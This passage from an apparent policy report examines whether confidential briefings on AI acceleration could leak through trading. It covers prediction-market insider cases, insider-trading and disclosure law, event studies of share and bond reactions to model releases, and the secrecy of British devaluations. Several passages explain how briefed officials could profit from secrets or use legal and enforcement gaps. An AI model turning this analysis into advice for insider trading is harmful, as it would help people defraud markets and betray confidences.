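Observers can also infer a secret from unusual price movements. In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, wanted to know which material fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. The answer was classified. Alchian listed the candidate metals and compared the share prices of the companies that produced them. The shares of the Lithium Corporation of America had risen far more than the rest. He correctly concluded that the material was lithium, circulated his answer inside RAND and soon had to withdraw it.

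Joseph Newhard reconstructed the exercise in *The Stock Market Speaks* (2014), using prices around the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the first US test of a bomb with solid lithium fuel. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 48% within three weeks. They ended the month up 28% and the year up 461%, well ahead of the other companies and the wider market.

Alchian needed no source inside the weapons programme, but the people buying the shares may have had one. Employees and suppliers could have noticed large government orders, and somebody could have talked. Much of the rise Newhard measured also came after the explosion, when the test was public but the fuel was still secret. A single success may also make the method look more reliable than it is, because wrong guesses, such as beryllium, are rarely published.

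The danger for an AI briefing comes from what the government does afterward. If ministers order large amounts of computing equipment or electrical capacity, the suppliers' share prices may move, and an observer who knows which companies to watch could infer that something has changed, even if officials say nothing.

### Bets on secret military operations

In the coup cases, anyone who wanted to profit needed a listed company that the coup would affect. Prediction markets remove that need by selling contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so an official can bet directly on a secret. Several recent cases involve people accused or suspected of doing this.

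The most prominent defendant is Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he began working around 8 December 2025 on plans for the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and had signed agreements not to reveal classified information. Prosecutors allege that he opened an account on the prediction market Polymarket on 26 December and placed about 13 bets on events such as Maduro losing power by the end of January. US forces seized Maduro on 3 January. Van Dyke allegedly bet between $33,000 and $34,000 and made a $409,881 profit.

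Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty to these charges. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) reports that jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026 in the first insider-trading trial over a prediction market. His lawyers intend to argue that people did not widely regard such trading by military personnel as illegal or improper. Whether or not that argument succeeds in court, officials who share this belief may see little harm in betting on what they learn in a briefing, even if they would never speak to a reporter or a foreign agent.

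Israeli authorities announced charges against a military reservist and a civilian on 12 February 2026. The defence ministry, the police and the security service Shin Bet said in a joint statement that the pair were suspected of betting on future operations using information available to the reservist (CP24, *2 Israelis charged with using classified military information to place bets*, 2026). The charges include bribery and obstruction of justice. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the authorities had arrested others over similar bets.

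According to JNS's *After secret briefing, IAF reservist allegedly told friend to bet*, prosecutors say in the indictment that the air force reservist attended a secret briefing before Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran and passed the information to the civilian. They say the two won a total of $152,331 in a betting market.

Later reports suggest, on weaker evidence, that the problem may be wider. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* reported the arrest of another air force officer. It added that an officer in a similar case in May had claimed that "the entire Israel Air Force is involved in gambling," though he was under suspicion and had an obvious reason to say so. In August, The Yeshiva World's *BETTING SCANDAL* relayed an Israeli television report that a major, apparently the same officer, would probably be charged with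 breach of trust, pending a hearing.

Well-timed bets by unidentified people are weaker evidence of a leak. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War* describes an account whose first bet was about $1,000 on a US strike on Iran, placed roughly ten hours before the attack of 21 June 2025. That is suspicious, but people who follow a crisis closely also bet on it, and some will pick the right day by luck. A fair test would also count the accounts that made similar bets on days when no attack happened.

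A large bet can also unintentionally reveal part of the secret behind it. A rival intelligence service that watched a thinly traded contract could notice a sudden rise and infer, as Alchian did from lithium shares, that someone had inside information. In the civil case against Van Dyke, the regulator's enforcement director accused him of putting service members' lives and security at risk, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione. Unusual trading also helps investigators. Reports of it appeared soon after the Maduro raid, and prosecutors say Van Dyke reacted by asking Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email.

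### The law on officials who trade

The case against Van Dyke relies on commodities law. According to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), the Justice Department and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had never before applied that law's insider-trading provisions to a prediction market. They had also never charged anyone under its "Eddie Murphy rule", which prohibits trading on confidential government information and takes its nickname from *Trading Places*, a film about a stolen crop report.

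The rule covers these bets only if the contracts count as "swaps" under the Commodity Exchange Act. The CFTC says they do. According to Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026), the agency's enforcement director called the idea that insider trading is allowed on prediction markets a "myth". Manatt's *The Van Dyke Enforcement Actions* notes that no court had squarely settled the question when the case began. The judge rejected the defence's request to dismiss the charges on this ground, but Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, reports that the swap question remains for trial.

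The law is clearer for shares. In the United States, a person who trades on material non-public information commits fraud if the trade breaches a duty of trust. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to trade. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that members of Congress, their staff and federal officials owe such a duty. It also requires members and senior officials to disclose trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days. It does not apply to officials of other governments.

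A foreign official could still break the general rule. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source is fraud. Under the securities regulator's rules, agreeing to keep information confidential can create that duty. A government could therefore strengthen a later case by having each recipient sign a confidentiality agreement before the briefing.

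Where the trade takes place also matters. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court limited the main US securities-fraud provision to trades in shares listed on US exchanges and other transactions made in the United States. The provision could cover an official in Seoul who bought shares in the chip designer Nvidia on a New York exchange, but probably not if the official bought shares in a Korean chipmaker on the Korean exchange, where only Korean law would apply.

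The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits anyone from using inside information to deal in securities traded on EU markets, even if the dealing takes place outside the EU. It expressly covers people who obtained the information through their job or duties, which would include a briefed official. Britain kept a similar regulation after Brexit and also has a criminal offence of insider dealing, under the Criminal Justice Act 1993, with a maximum sentence of ten years. That offence requires a link to the UK, such as a trader who was in the country or a market regulated there. Only an individual can commit it, so it doesn't cover a government that uses a briefing to rearrange its own investments.

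These laws have gaps that an informed official could use. Insider-dealing rules mostly don't cover ordinary currency trading, which is one reason Kurov and colleagues expected to find evidence of leaks in trading of the pound. The laws are even harder to enforce across borders, because a prosecutor needs foreign account records and custody of the suspect, and serving presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers are immune from prosecution in other countries' courts. The laws therefore do least to deter the most senior foreign officials, who are also the hardest to leave out of a briefing.

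### Testing for trades after an AI briefing

None of these studies concerns a briefing about AI, and their methods would transfer poorly to one. Much of the drift in the British data came in the last half hour before release, although officials had the figures for a day. Kurov and colleagues explain that buying earlier exposes an informed trader to other news that may move the price the wrong way, while rushing in at the last moment drives up the cost of the trade. News of AI acceleration has no scheduled release, so an informed trader would probably buy over days or weeks, and a researcher would not know which half hour to examine.

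The small number of events is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a share's abnormal return varies by about 2% a day, so that its four-day return varies by about 4%. A leak that raises the price by 1.6%, the average gain in the coup study, could not be distinguished from normal variation in a single case. It would take about 25 similar cases for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero, and there may never be that many comparable AI briefings. The leading AI and chip companies are also far larger than United Fruit was, so a minister's private purchase would hardly move their prices.

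A price record with no suspicious movements would therefore be weak evidence that a briefing stayed secret, and no evidence against spying by someone who had no interest in trading. Regulators can investigate better than academics because they can obtain account records. With a list of everyone who attended a briefing, they could check whether attendees, their relatives or their friends bought shares or placed bets in the following weeks. For officials abroad, they would need help from the foreign government, which may not want to find out that one of its ministers was trading.

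## How share and bond prices react to AI news

A trader who hears early about AI acceleration profits only if prices move once the news is public, and only if the trader has guessed which way. Event studies of AI news give evidence on both points. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, writes the abnormal return as

AR = R − (α + βR_m)

Here R is the share's return and R_m is the market's. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate α and β from the months before the event.

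*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that the chip designer Nvidia lost 17.0% between the market closes on 24 and 27 January 2025, as investors reacted to a cheap Chinese model, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 1.5%. If Nvidia's α was zero and its β was 2, the market's fall would explain a drop of 3.0%, leaving an abnormal return of −14.0%. That would be nearly five times the normal variation if Nvidia's abnormal return usually varied by about 3% a day. The calculation shows that something unusual happened to Nvidia, but not whether the model or other news that day caused it.

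### Share prices around 65 model releases

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) is the largest study of AI releases and share prices. It measures weekly growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. A company's AI exposure is how closely its share price moved with that growth over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the overall market. For each release, the study compares the most exposed fifth of US companies with the least exposed fifth.

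They counted 29 releases by five leading developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 by others. The table gives the average gap in returns between the two groups of companies. The adjusted figures remove six known influences on share returns, including the market, company size and recent momentum. The numbers in brackets are t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error). A value of about 2 is significant at the 5% level.

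| Trading days around the release | Leading developers, raw | Leading developers, adjusted | Others, raw | Others, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before to day after | 1.13% (2.59) | 0.61% (1.62) | 0.46% (1.49) | 0.28% (1.19) |
| Release day and day after | 0.70% (1.95) | 0.45% (1.53) | 0.38% (1.58) | 0.15% (0.86) |
| Release day to five days after | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.98% (2.60) | 0.25% (0.72) |

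Exposed companies gained around leading releases, but the adjustment removes nearly half of the effect, and the rest is significant only at the 10% level, in the longest window. Borri and colleagues call the response to other developers' releases more muted, but the difference between the two responses could easily be chance. In the longest window it is about 0.75 percentage points before adjustment, with a standard error of roughly 0.65 if the two estimates are independent.

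Part of the gain came before the releases, which could reflect early knowledge of them. From five days before a leading release to ten days after it, the gap between high- and low-exposure companies reached about 3.5%. But high-exposure companies also outperformed by 0.34% a week in weeks without a leading release, which would add up to about 1.1% over 16 trading days, the length of that window. Public speculation about an expected release could explain some of the rest.

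AppLovin, which helps mobile app developers advertise, was the S&P 500 company most positively exposed to AI news, and the travel company Expedia also ranked high. The vaccine maker Moderna had the most negative exposure, and the chip designer AMD also had negative exposure. The average across the high-technology industry was close to zero, so an official who heard about a coming model and simply bought technology shares would have had little reason to expect the gains in the table.

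The measure estimates each company's exposure from thirteen weekly observations, so any single estimate is noisy. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of global AI use, and its users are probably more technical than most. The sample covers only about two years, when AI was spreading fast.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Averages over many releases hide large reactions to a few. Taboga compares two Chinese models that came close to the best US models of their time. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The returns below are raw price changes over the days when market commentators thought investors were reacting to each model.

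| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | 1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | 2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |

The broad US indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. For R1, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (pieces of text the model reads), compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and it reported training costs far below the usual estimates for leading models. Chip companies lost the most after this news because developers who could build good models so cheaply might need fewer chips.

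Kimi K3 carried no such message. Moonshot priced it like a leading model, and running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's best model at the time. Investors seem to have treated it as one more strong competitor. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers that sold similar models and had few other businesses, fell the most. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses elsewhere, barely moved.

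Prices also reacted at different speeds. R1 was public for several days before prices moved much, and the reaction came after outside analyses and usage data had circulated. Meanwhile, anyone could download the model and read DeepSeek's claims. The profitable knowledge was what this public news meant, which a technical adviser could work out without secret information. By July 2026 investors were watching for Chinese releases, and prices reacted to Kimi K3 almost at once.

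Even someone who foresaw R1's effect on chip demand might have misjudged the trade over a longer period. Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier, because cheaper AI led people to use far more of it. Selling quickly was profitable because the shares initially fell, but this growth suggests that investors had been too pessimistic about demand.

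Taboga does not claim that the models caused these price changes. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and during the July window chip shares fell more broadly and the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Choosing the dates also takes judgement, and a researcher who picks the days on which prices moved will always find a reaction.

### Companies that AI may replace

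Some news about AI capability harms companies whose services AI could replace. Gong studied Anthropic's early 2026 announcements that its AI agents could modernise old business software, including programs in COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still use. The sample had eight companies that maintain or modernise old systems for customers, 16 financial companies that probably depend on such systems, and seven other software companies as the benchmark.

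In the three trading days centred on 24 February 2026, the service companies fell 6.4% relative to the benchmark, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The financial companies fell 2.6%, which is hard to explain with a simple theory of who gains, because cheaper modernisation ought to help a bank with old software to replace. In the days around a report on AI and jobs on 5 March, the service companies hardly moved and the financial companies fell 3.1%.

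Gong acknowledges that these results are exploratory. The paper concentrates on 24 February partly because the differences between companies were largest then. Shares in the same industry also tend to fall together, so the standard errors are probably too small. Most of the fall came on 23 February, when CNBC covered the story. If the window starts on 24 February instead, the service companies' loss shrinks from 6.4% to 0.9%. Misdating the news by one day can therefore hide most of the reaction or make it look like a leak.

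A month later, investors reacted to a model that Anthropic had not yet announced. Fortune reported on 26 March 2026 that Anthropic had left unpublished files, including a draft blog post, in online storage that anyone could search. The draft presented a new model, Claude Mythos, as more capable than anything the company had released, and warned about what the model could do in cyberattacks. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its website's publishing system. The same story included Anthropic's confirmation that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

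The next day, shares in large security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, fell by about 6%, and a fund that tracks the sector fell 4.5%. Investors apparently feared that AI would do some of these companies' work or help attackers defeat their products. These are raw single-day falls, so other factors may have caused part of them.

This case resembles a government briefing more closely than any ordinary release does. The leak disclosed the name of an unreleased model and a description of its abilities, which a government might also receive in confidence. Anyone who had read the draft a day early and bet against the security companies could have made about 6% before costs. But the draft's warning about cyberattacks made it clear which companies were at risk. A briefing that said only that AI research was speeding up would be much less useful to a trader.

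### A share price that rose on news of a delay

Anthropic's shares provide an example in the other direction. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend).

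The company also said it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build later ones. According to Reuters' *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026), Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. He also said that AI could not yet build its successors without people but might soon be able to. No listed company had come closer to announcing that it would slow its own AI acceleration.

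Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They closed up 15.86%, which added about $190 billion to the company's value, according to the Korean report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45%, so the abnormal return was 14.4% with a β of 1 and 13.0% with a β of 2. A trader told in advance of the planned pause might well have sold the shares and missed this rise.

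The β is a guess because 30 November was only the shares' seventh day of trading. Event studies normally use about 100 days or more to estimate how a share usually moves, and six days are too few to tell whether a move of this size was unusual for Anthropic. The shares had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

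That earlier rise could make an investigator suspect that someone knew about the announcement. But the shares had just fallen below their offering price of $83, and bargain-hunters may have been buying on both days. Rumours that Anthropic had used AI to defeat encryption also spread over the weekend, although the company did not confirm them and some experts dismissed some of the claims. Investors who believed the rumours could have bought the shares because they took them as a sign of rapid progress, in which case the rise was a response to acceleration rather than to delay. An investigator can't distinguish between these explanations using a single day's prices.

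정 notes that security companies' shares rose the same day, with Palo Alto Networks up 10.1% and CrowdStrike up 8.3%, after Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In March, the same companies' shares had fallen about 6% on news of an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Perhaps investors in March expected AI to replace security products, while those in November expected frightened customers to buy more of them. Both arguments are reasonable, and a trader who bet on a repeat of March's fall would have lost money in November.

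### Bond yields around releases

Government bonds provide a different test, because their payments don't depend on the success of any AI company. A bond's yield is the annual return for someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it is repaid, so yields fall when prices rise. In the standard theory, people who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so news of faster growth should raise yields. Fear that AI might kill everyone should raise them too, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. Greater uncertainty would lower yields, because people would save more as a precaution.

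Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around 30 release dates of flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

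Many other things move bond yields, and 30 dates make a small sample. Andrews and Farboodi therefore redrew the release dates at random within each year 5,000 times to see how often chance would produce changes as large. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, the probability was 3.9% for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release and 13.2% for a window of 30 days. A second test, which kept the release dates fixed and shifted the yield data forwards and backwards, gave 8.0% and 15.0% for the same windows. Only the shorter window provides reasonable evidence of an effect.

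They then separated good news about the pace of AI from bad, using the forecasting website Metaculus. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was significant only for the first group. This is the closest the research comes to measuring the effect of news about AI acceleration, but a forecast of when general AI will arrive can change for many reasons other than AI's role in research.

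The direction of the effect is puzzling. In a simple version of the standard theory, the effect implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome is either a disaster that ends humanity or abundance so great that money no longer matters. It would be strange for faster AI progress to make investors expect either slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome.

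Economists have proposed other explanations, which could account for lower yields even if investors expected faster growth. AI's profits may go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income and want safe assets. Or AI may enrich shareholders while the households whose demand sets bond prices expect to become poorer. Kung and Paron also question whether lower yields mean lower growth expectations in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, published in the newsletter thetwocents. Related work by Kung and colleagues, which Andrews and Farboodi cite, suggests that investors expect AI to improve the US government's finances, which would make its debt safer.

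Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, complicated the result by including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He studied 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. Fifteen trading days after a closed release, the yield on 30-year US government bonds was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower than 15 days before it, relative to trend. The probability of a change that large by chance was 1% or less. After an open release, the yield was 0.11 to 0.15 points higher, and the probability of a change that large by chance was 4% to 8%. When he pooled all 47 releases, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

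The fall after closed releases held up better in his checks than the rise after open ones. When he used median changes, most of the rise fell within the range that random dates produced. His 95% confidence intervals were also slightly too narrow, containing the true value only about 91% or 92% of the time. He found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer and those that pushed them back, the split on which Andrews and Farboodi rely. The two studies use different samples, so neither result refutes the other, but the link between bond yields and the pace of AI looks less secure.

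A reaction of this size would still be worth trading on. A fall of 0.15 percentage points in the yield raises the price of a typical 30-year bond by about 2.5%, and the US government bond market is so large that even a big purchase could go unnoticed. Foreign central banks and finance ministries already hold and trade these bonds, so a briefed government could make the trade and explain it as routine.

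Yields began to fall before the releases, often ten days or more ahead. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some outsiders had early access to the models. METR, for instance, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. But the public can also learn about the timing of releases in harmless ways. Björkegren notes that Polymarket prices began to signal the release of GPT-5 four days beforehand. Early movements in yields are therefore weak evidence of leaks.

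### Knowing the news without knowing the trade

News of AI acceleration could push most prices in either direction, for reasons that investors could defend.

| Asset | Why it might rise | Why it might fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Developers buy more computing power to run AI researchers | AI finds ways to train models with fewer chips |
| The developer | It gains a lead over its competitors | Governments impose a pause or strict rules |
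| Competing developers | The whole industry looks more valuable | They fall too far behind to catch up |
| Software and security companies | Customers spend more on new tools or protection | AI does their work instead |
| Long-term government bonds | Savers want safe assets | Faster growth makes saving less attractive |

A tip is worth much less when the trader doesn't know which way the price will move. Suppose news will move a share by 6% and an early trader guesses the direction correctly 60% of the time. The trader gains 6% six times in ten and loses 6% the other four, for an average profit of 1.2% before costs. Someone who knows the direction for certain makes five times as much. Gong's February result and the two reactions of security companies suggest that even sensible guesses about AI news can be wrong.

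But a trader doesn't always need to know which way a share price will move. Options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, can be combined to pay out if the price moves far enough either way. The trader loses money if the price moves too little to cover the cost of the options. A prediction-market contract on the date of a release is simpler, because a person who knows the date knows which side to take. Dates and model names are therefore the easiest parts of a briefing to trade on, and a general statement that research is speeding up is the hardest.

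The results for model releases apply only partly to acceleration. When a company releases a model, customers can buy it, competitors can see what they must match, and the price is set, all on the same day. Acceleration inside a company has none of these effects at first. It is valuable because products may arrive sooner, and investors would have to believe the company's measurements before they acted. A confidential official account could also reveal much more than a release if it gave a date for fully automated research, and reactions to past releases cannot show how investors would respond to that.

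Better tests are becoming possible because Anthropic's index of its own research, METR's assessment and OpenAI's reports all appeared on known dates in autumn 2026 and were about acceleration rather than a product. Researchers could examine share and bond prices around those dates, though there are still too few dates for reliable statistics. Since this information is public, any reaction would also indicate how much news a later briefing could still add.

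### What a listed developer must disclose

Traders who learn of an AI developer's acceleration early lose their advantage once it becomes public, so it matters whether the developer can lawfully keep it secret while governments receive briefings. Private companies have few continuing duties to inform the public. Companies listed in the United States have more, but they have no general duty under US law to publish all material information immediately.

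Form 8-K requires companies to announce certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of chief executive, within four business days. A research breakthrough is not on the list, although a company may report one voluntarily. The theft of model weights could require a report, because the form covers material cybersecurity incidents. For these incidents, the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, and the US Attorney General can delay the report if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

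In their quarterly and annual reports, companies must describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the business. These could include AI doing a growing share of research. Between reports, companies can usually stay silent lawfully. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, though a half-truth can.

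Half-truths are a concern for Anthropic, whose listing document said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. If Anthropic met the threshold and told a foreign government in confidence, repeating "may" in its next public report could mislead investors. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue over a report that described a risk as hypothetical when the company allegedly knew it had already occurred.

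Nasdaq's rules go further than the 8-K by telling listed companies to disclose material information promptly, but they allow delay if publication would harm the company's plans and it can keep the matter confidential. If rumours or unusual trading suggest a leak, the exchange may press the company for an announcement. US law lets the company answer "no comment" but forbids a false denial, the subject of *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a Supreme Court case about secret merger talks. A company that normally denies false rumours and then declines to comment on a true one may confirm it by accident.

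A separate rule, Regulation FD, limits selective disclosure. If a listed US company gives material non-public information to a market professional, or to a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, it must also publish the information, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not. The rule exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of confidence or who expressly agree to keep the information secret.

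Regulation FD does not cover disclosures to a foreign minister who owns no shares, but it might cover disclosures to a government with an investment fund. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority both invested in Anthropic before it listed, and if officials who direct such a fund attended a company briefing, the fund could count as a shareholder likely to trade. The company could deal with this by having the officials sign a confidentiality agreement first. The rule applies only to the company and people acting for it, so it would not restrict a US official who passed the same information to another government.

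The Securities Exchange Act also contains a narrow national-security exemption, in section 13(b)(3). It covers people who cooperate with a federal agency under a specific written directive, issued by the agency's head on presidential authority. It releases them only from the duties to keep accurate accounts and maintain internal accounting controls. Companies must still file current reports and comply with Regulation FD and the law on fraud.

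The regulator's Rule 0-6 is more useful for secrecy because it keeps classified information out of public filings. If the government classified the details of an acceleration programme, the company could not put them in a report. But a company's own research results do not become classified merely because it shares them with officials, and a misleading public statement would still be misleading even if the relevant details were classified.

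By contrast, under Article 17 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, a company that has agreed to have its shares traded in the EU must publish as soon as possible any inside information that directly concerns it. The company may delay if publication would harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the information confidential, and the delay does not contradict what it last told the public. Since June 2026, companies have not had to announce the intermediate steps of a long process, such as a negotiation.

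This rule covers European suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. If a briefed ministry leaked news of a large order that ASML was keeping confidential, and the rumour was accurate enough, ASML would have to announce the order as soon as possible. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing does not bring it under the rule.

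## Historical cases of governments sharing secrets with other governments

Governments shared market-moving secrets long before AI, and some of the best records concern currency devaluations. From the end of the Second World War until 1971, most major currencies had fixed exchange rates against the US dollar. A government that planned to devalue (lower its currency's fixed rate) often wanted to warn other governments because it needed their support. But anyone it warned could sell the currency at the old rate and buy it back for less after the announcement. That person would know which way the price would move, unlike a trader with a tip about AI acceleration, so devaluations are a hard test of whether briefed governments keep quiet.

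### The 1949 devaluation

Britain cut the pound from $4.03 to $2.80 on Sunday 18 September 1949. The Bank of England had been working out since February 1948 whom to tell in advance, and it feared that a leak would start a run on the pound. *The 1949 Devaluation* (Naef, 2022) describes early drafts of the Bank's plan with two question marks next to "U.S.A." Later drafts gave the Americans between two and six days' notice.

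The Americans ultimately got 11 days' notice of the pound's devaluation. On 7 September 1949 Stafford Cripps, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), read a prepared statement to US and Canadian ministers in Washington, which survives in the UK Cabinet's *Statement Made by the Chancellor of the Exchequer* (1949). He named 18 September as the date but left the new rate open so that the ministers could comment on it later. He begged them to tell nobody, warning that a leak could cost Britain "many scores of millions of dollars" of its reserves, the gold and foreign currency it used to support the pound. US planners had asked only for a rough idea of the rate and the timing.

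Cripps kept the secret meeting small. His report on the trip, the UK Cabinet's *The Washington Discussions, 7th-12th September, 1949* (1949), lists seven ministers and two ambassadors as present, six of them foreign. No officials attended and nobody took notes. Two senior Americans who joined most of the later talks stayed out when the exchange rate came up. The meeting was hidden within a large public conference, where about 50 people attended welcoming speeches that afternoon.

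Other governments heard much later. In his *Letter from Clement Attlee to John A. Costello* (1949), Britain's prime minister gave his Irish counterpart the exact rate about a day ahead and apologised for the short notice. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which supervised exchange rates, was entitled to at least 72 hours' notice of a large devaluation, but Britain consulted it only the day before. A US diplomat's telegram, *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Holmes) to the Secretary of State* (1949), reports that British union and industry leaders heard on the Sunday itself, before the broadcast.

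Telling so few people about the devaluation in advance angered those left out. TIME's *International* described Western European statesmen as "still muttering angrily" about the lack of consultation, and American Foreign Relations' *International Monetary Fund and World Bank* reports outrage at the IMF as well. Cripps also made the unequal treatment public. In *Statement Broadcast by the Right Hon. Sir Stafford Cripps* (1949), he said that the very first thing he had done in Washington was inform the Americans and Canadians. The anger had little practical effect, since at least 19 countries followed Britain and devalued. In return for the early notice, Cripps got friendly assurances that the United States did not intend to cancel out the devaluation with higher tariffs or a cheaper dollar.

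No leak from the meeting has come to light, and Britain's heavy losses came before it. According to Naef's figures, Britain's gold and dollar reserves fell from £318.2 million in January to £190.2 million in early September, a loss of about $517 million. The dollar account reached its lowest point, $3.2 million, on the day Cripps spoke. Traders had expected a devaluation for months, so importers hurried to buy dollar goods and foreign customers put off paying for British ones.

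The same expectation makes a silent leak almost impossible to detect. Anyone trading on Cripps's secret would have behaved just like the many people who had guessed it. The Spectator's *A Spectator's Notebook* (1949) noted that people had even predicted the right day, and left open whether this was a leak or good reasoning. They could have worked out the day because the dates of the Washington talks were public and the announcement was almost certain to come on a Sunday, when markets were closed.

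The ministers' silence is also weak evidence of how well governments keep secrets. In the basic model of leak risk, six people who know a secret for 11 days have a 0.9% chance of leaking it if each leaks at a rate of 0.1% a week. At ten times that rate, the chance is still 9%, so silence was likely at either rate.

An earlier secret of the same kind had leaked. The Spectator's columnist was in Geneva on the Sunday in 1931 when Britain stopped exchanging pounds for gold, and a British delegate told him of a rumour that it had happened. He telephoned a London newspaper and learned that the news was "a dead secret till midnight", but the German delegation had been spreading it around Geneva. He did not explain how the Germans knew.

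### The 1967 devaluation

Britain devalued again on Saturday 18 November 1967, from $2.80 to $2.40, and this time it lost control of the news two days beforehand. The fullest account is Newton's *The Sterling Devaluation of 1967, the International Economy and Post-War Social Democracy* (2010). Officials had been preparing since 1965 under the initials F.U., for "forever unmentionable". Their "War Book" scheduled when to tell other governments, with the United States and Germany ahead of other industrial countries.

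On 8 November, the prime minister, Harold Wilson, and his chancellor, James Callaghan, chose the date for devaluation but kept looking for a large long-term loan that might make it unnecessary. They had sent Denis Rickett, a senior Treasury official, to ask European governments how they would react to a devaluation, without revealing that Britain was actively considering one. Rickett then flew to Washington. In *Memorandum From Secretary of the Treasury Fowler to President Johnson* (1967), Henry Fowler, the US Treasury secretary, relayed Rickett's message that Britain might have to devalue "perhaps within a week" unless it received substantial long-term credit.

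Cripps had told the Americans what Britain had decided, whereas Rickett asked them for $3 billion. The Americans had to act on the request, so they took it to the IMF and the central banks of the main industrial countries, and more people learned of it. Wilson and Callaghan settled on devaluation on 13 November, but President Lyndon Johnson then pressed European governments for a rescue. Britain kept negotiating for a loan it no longer wanted, in what Newton calls a "charade" to prevent the pound from collapsing.

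On Thursday 16 November the Cabinet approved the devaluation. The same day, newspapers and the BBC reported that Britain was negotiating a rescue. They were right that talks were under way but wrong about the outcome, and the pound rose. Then a Labour MP, Robert Sheldon, asked Callaghan in Parliament what conditions the lenders would impose. Callaghan could not confirm a loan because none was coming, and a denial might have set off a wave of selling. He declined to comment, and traders concluded that the government was considering devaluation.

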